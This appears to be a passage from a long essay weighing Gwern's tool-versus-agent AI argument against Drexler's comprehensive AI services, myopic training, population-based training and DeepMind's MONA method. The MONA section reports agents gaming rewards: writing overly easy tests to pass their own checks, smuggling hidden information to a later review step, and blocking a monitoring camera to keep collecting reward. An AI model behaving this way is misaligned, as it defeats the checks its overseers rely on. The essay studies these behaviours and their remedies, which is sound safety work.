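Results from 2025 helped clarify how much Barak's adapter contributes. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone, mainly rewarding correct answers that a computer could check. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71%. The adapter may have used little computation compared with pretraining, but it had a large effect. However, the "actions" here were written steps of reasoning, and a model trained this way can still serve as a tool.

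Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, asked whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out what is already there. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with very many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. The training seemed mainly to make the models choose good lines of reasoning that they could already produce. This supports Barak on where the ability comes from, but someone with hundreds of different answers still needs a way to tell which is right. The training runs were also small by today's standards.

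More recent evidence compares models that predict text about equally well. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

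Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those whose pretrained base models predicted text equally well, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models. Ivanov isn't sure whether the same is true of the leading companies' private models. If it is, the adapter accounts for far more of recent progress than one would expect from Barak's 99.9%, though some of the gain may come from improvements made after pretraining other than reinforcement learning.

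The timing of progress fits this as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, notes that Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because large-scale reinforcement learning reached them later. The causes are hard to separate, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within the same few months, models also began writing out their reasoning and using more computation to answer questions.

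### When AI improves pretraining

Progress in pretraining has since sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This seems to favour Barak, since the pretrained model, his "forklift", is improving quickly.

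However, general measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest models may differ in how well they use a longer output. If the researchers are right, better prediction doesn't automatically make a model better at long chains of work, and the model has to learn from something else how to use what it knows.

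If AI agents designed some of the improvements to pretraining, Barak could say that the gain still came from predicting static data. Gwern could say that agents had produced the better predictor by running experiments and choosing among designs, which is what he meant by actions in designing a network. A company that refused to use agents in its research would then end up with worse tools. But the finished model could still be a tool, so this would show only that developers need agents to build the best AI.

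OpenAI's figures don't show who or what designed the improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary default explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of human research, and then scaled up quickly. According to Lorica, Pachocki himself thinks that a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. The jump in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence for Gwern's argument. A similar jump would be much stronger evidence if laboratories could trace it to their agents' experiments.

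## The argument applied to bounded services and short-horizon systems

Gwern argued against AI that only gives advice and leaves people to act. Two other safety proposals let AI act but restrict what it does or how far ahead it aims. Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which many systems each do a bounded task. Other researchers have proposed training systems to pursue only immediate results. Developers who adopt either proposal give up something an unrestricted agent could do, so competition might gradually push them away from both, as Gwern expects it to push them away from tool AIs.

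### Drexler's case for services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. In a summary with the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) writes that a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation program might contain extensive knowledge of history and engineering and still only translate the text it is given.

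The collection is comprehensive because one of its services builds new ones. This answers Bostrom's objection, quoted by Gwern, that writing special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy is infeasible because many of the tasks would change before the work was done. In Drexler's model, the collection can build missing services as they are needed, so it is generally intelligent even if no single service is.

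A service can also be an agent. Drexler counts self-driving cars as an application of services, and his model includes "stable, task-oriented AI agents". Gwern's essay links to Drexler's report and describes it as arguing that "narrow-domain tool AI" will win economically, which overlooks the services that are agents. A robotaxi, for example, does one bounded job with no human in the loop. Much of the economic argument therefore does not count against CAIS. The remaining dispute is whether one broad system with open-ended goals would beat many bounded ones.

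Drexler thinks such a system would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services already provide. People value AI for particular things it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job requires every ability. Separate components are also easier to test, and a developer can have some systems propose competing designs and others check them for flaws. Optimising a system for one job tends to remove abilities the job doesn't need, because they use resources, just as a car designed for racing lacks room for a busload of passengers.

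AI could also improve rapidly without an agent that rewrites itself. One system might search for better training methods, another test them and a third use them to build products, with the results improving the tools for the next round. Reasoner, a commenter on a review of Drexler's report, wrote that what Gwern describes as systems improving themselves looks more like a group of services improving each other. That seems right about the 2016 papers on network design. A program that picks the number of layers in a network does a bounded job and stops, so some of Gwern's evidence for the performance argument fits Drexler's model equally well.

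Drexler also addresses the delays that human involvement can cause. He argues that although participating in research can delay it, people can set its objectives and monitor it for danger from outside the loop without slowing it. But he makes this claim only for basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods. He expects applications that affect the world to need extensive human involvement, and leaves their problems aside. Monitoring from outside also works only if people can keep up, and Anthropic's staff already struggle to read what their agents write.

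Drexler concedes that fast decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, will tend to go to AI. Strategic decisions are slower, and he argues that if AI systems can make excellent decisions, "then they can suggest excellent options". American planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for immediate strikes. Leaders could likewise take their time approving plans and let machines carry out the urgent parts. Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

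### The objections

Scott Alexander showed his review of Drexler, *Book Review* (2019), to some people, who thought superintelligent agents more likely than superintelligent services. Many of them brought up Gwern's essay. Alexander didn't take a side. His own difficulty was that if services are less effective than an unrestricted agent, there will be pressure to build the agent eventually. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler denies that services would be less effective, but he also expects people to build a general agent "unless actively prevented", partly because so many of them want to. He hopes that powerful services will exist first and help contain it.

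Shah objected that training one system on a whole task usually works better than assembling parts that people designed. It had already worked better in computer vision and language processing. He expected services to come first because structured approaches need less computation, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he used writing the comments as his example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while drawing on a wide range of background knowledge, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He saw a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

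Ngo also doubted that leaders would keep their authority. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's implementation of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then combine its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

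This applies Gwern's economic argument to executives, where it is weaker because an executive can refuse to be replaced and a board may want somebody to hold responsible. Drexler's defence also has a weakness, because he suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". A leader who picks by instinct from a list that an AI wrote has lost most of the control over the decision, despite still having the authority to make it.

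Wei Dai, replying to Shah, asked what would stop people from building a general agent out of services as soon as they could. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer and drops the requirement that people be able to read the plan, so that machines can carry it out directly. The service stays within its limits on time and resources, but no such limits apply to the plan's effects on the world. Shah thought long-term planning might be harder to build than the other services, but granted that the arguments for this weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

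### Drexler in 2023, and teams of agents

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after large language models had become widespread. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and admitted that one general model could now translate, summarise and write code. He thought this significantly, but not decisively, weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that people would probably build general agents, though he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than task-focused agents working together. Gwern's argument is mostly a prediction about what people will build, so their views on that point had become quite close.

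Branwen and Drexler still differ over what people need, and the large teams of agents now in use partly support each view. A team is usually many copies of one general model. One copy divides up the job, others do the pieces, and another checks the results. Drexler described this division of labour, and people usually still set the goal.

The teams are organised much as Drexler expected, but their components are closer to those that Shah and Gwern expected. Drexler thought optimisation would leave a translator able to do little besides translate. A copy of a general model that has been told to translate can also write software and make plans, given only a new instruction. Drexler's safety case also relies on diverse systems checking each other, and copies of one model make poor independent checks because they are likely to share blind spots.

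Ngo calls Drexler's services "myopic", meaning they aim to perform well in the current episode rather than over the whole future. He accepts that developers could train many services this way, but doubts that they could do the same for an overseer that allocates work to all the others. The overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and training episodes long enough to carry out and monitor complex plans.

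### What a longer horizon is worth

A myopic system chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises a discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here *r₀* is the reward now, *r₁* is the reward one step later, and γ is a number from 0 up to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the system is myopic.

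Suppose a video service is paid by the minute watched. A familiar video keeps a user watching for 10 minutes today and on each later day. An unfamiliar one keeps the user watching for only 6 minutes today, but creates a new interest worth 12 minutes on each later day. A myopic system recommends the familiar video. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the familiar video is worth 100 discounted minutes and the unfamiliar one 114, so a system with a longer horizon recommends the unfamiliar one. It does so whenever γ is above two thirds.

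Gwern's essay never discusses short-horizon training as a safety measure, so any argument against it has to be inferred from his examples. The best example is YouTube's recommender, where the company replaced a short-horizon system with a longer-horizon one because it worked better. However, the old system used prediction and the new one used reinforcement learning, so a reinforcement learner with the discount factor γ set to 0 would have been a cleaner test of how much the horizon contributed.

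Influence over users can be a problem even within a single step. Suppose one route would save a driver 20 minutes but only 30% of drivers would accept it, while another would save 10 minutes and 90% would accept it. An adviser that maximises minutes saved recommends the second, which saves an average of 9 minutes, against 6 for the first. It can also raise its score by exaggerating, since more drivers would then accept. Drexler's remedy is to judge advice by what happens *if* the user follows it. The first route then scores 20 and the second 10, and persuading more people does not raise the score. But he warned that if developers measure success by demand, competition may favour appealing advice over good advice, which is the kind of pressure that Gwern relies on.

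### Google Maps as a "secret agent"

Google Maps appears to be myopic, since it finds a good route for one driver and then does the same for the next. Gwern points out that this can make traffic worse for everyone, an effect known as Braess's paradox. In the textbook case, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 65 minutes.

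Adding an instant shortcut lets a driver use both narrow roads and neither wide one. Each driver does better by taking it, whatever the others do. When all 4,000 use it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A navigation program that gives every driver the best individual advice would cause this without planning anything.

Gwern makes the stronger claim that Google Maps has "evolved into an Agent AI" because Google runs tests on its users and receives data back from them. On this view, the real reward is the company's revenue from traffic and advertising, and the program as a whole pursues it even though no single route calculation does.

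Gwern only supposes that Google runs these tests. A firm that compares versions of an app and keeps the more popular one is also a slow and crude optimiser, and people make many of the decisions. This evidence seems too weak to call the program an agent. Still, as Gwern points out, selection from outside could favour long-term effects that the system was never trained to produce.

### An outer loop that undoes myopia

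In the comments under *Book Review*, a commenter called kenny argued that a tool becomes more clearly an agent once it keeps learning from data that its own output has influenced and its model of the world includes itself. David Krueger, who was studying the subject for his PhD, replied that developers have much more control over a system's incentives than this suggests. He said they can build systems that "just don't care about influencing the world", for instance because they are myopic, and that the ability to influence later feedback doesn't by itself give a system an incentive to do so. He saw good reasons to worry about agency emerging unintentionally, but called it only a hypothetical at that point.

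Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) later tested a similar idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They gave learners a game in which cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step. A myopic learner should always defect. They then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best.

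The outer loop compares total rewards over many steps. If a learner loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 3 at the next step, then over ten steps of cooperation it loses 10 points and gains 27, so it outscores one that always defects. The loop copies the cooperator, even though each learner's own training gives it no credit for later rewards. In the experiment, myopic learners sometimes became cooperative this way. Some learners using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, failed the test even without an outer loop.

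Cooperation was harmless here, but the same process could reward a recommender for changing its users. In a simulation of content recommendation, strong outer loops improved performance partly by changing who the users were or what they wanted. The researchers' remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, and with this change the learners passed the test. The experiment therefore gives some support to both Krueger and Gwern. Developers can keep a system myopic, but they have to control every process that selects it, including a company's practice of keeping whichever version earns the most.

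### Short-horizon training with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, have since proposed a way to keep the short horizon without losing all the benefits of a long one. In *MONA* (2025), they call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The system learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. What actually happens later does not affect the reward for that step.

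In the video example, an overseer could give the unfamiliar video a bonus for its expected later value. If the bonus is worth more than 4 minutes, the system learns to recommend that video. It doesn't learn this merely because users became hooked, unless the overseer foresaw that and approved.

The researchers tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy. In the second, a model prepared a loan application for review and then decided on it, and ordinary training taught it to pass hidden information from the first step to the second. In the third, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid, monitored by a camera so that the task would end after one box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block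 the camera and keep pushing boxes. MONA prevented these behaviors, even though the researchers gave it no way to detect them.

Two of the settings had only two steps and the third was a toy, so none shows how MONA would perform on a month-long project. Systems trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but much of the extra reward earned without it came from cheating. The more serious drawback is that the system can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. AlphaGo could learn simply from winning, but a Go program trained with MONA would depend on a judge who could see the point of each move when it was made.

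A system trained with MONA is still an agent, since it can act without anyone approving each action first. But it does not learn from the delayed results of its own actions, and Gwern argues that such learning accounts for much of agents' performance advantage. His reasoning implies that builders would drop MONA once a system trained on outcomes could find profitable strategies that their overseers miss, provided the extra profit exceeded the builders' own losses from any tricks the system learned.

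That would happen sooner in some businesses than in others. A company selling programming agents has a reason to prevent worthless tests, because they leave its customers with broken software. A video service may have little reason to prevent a strategy that makes people watch compulsively, since it earns the revenue and its users bear most of the harm.
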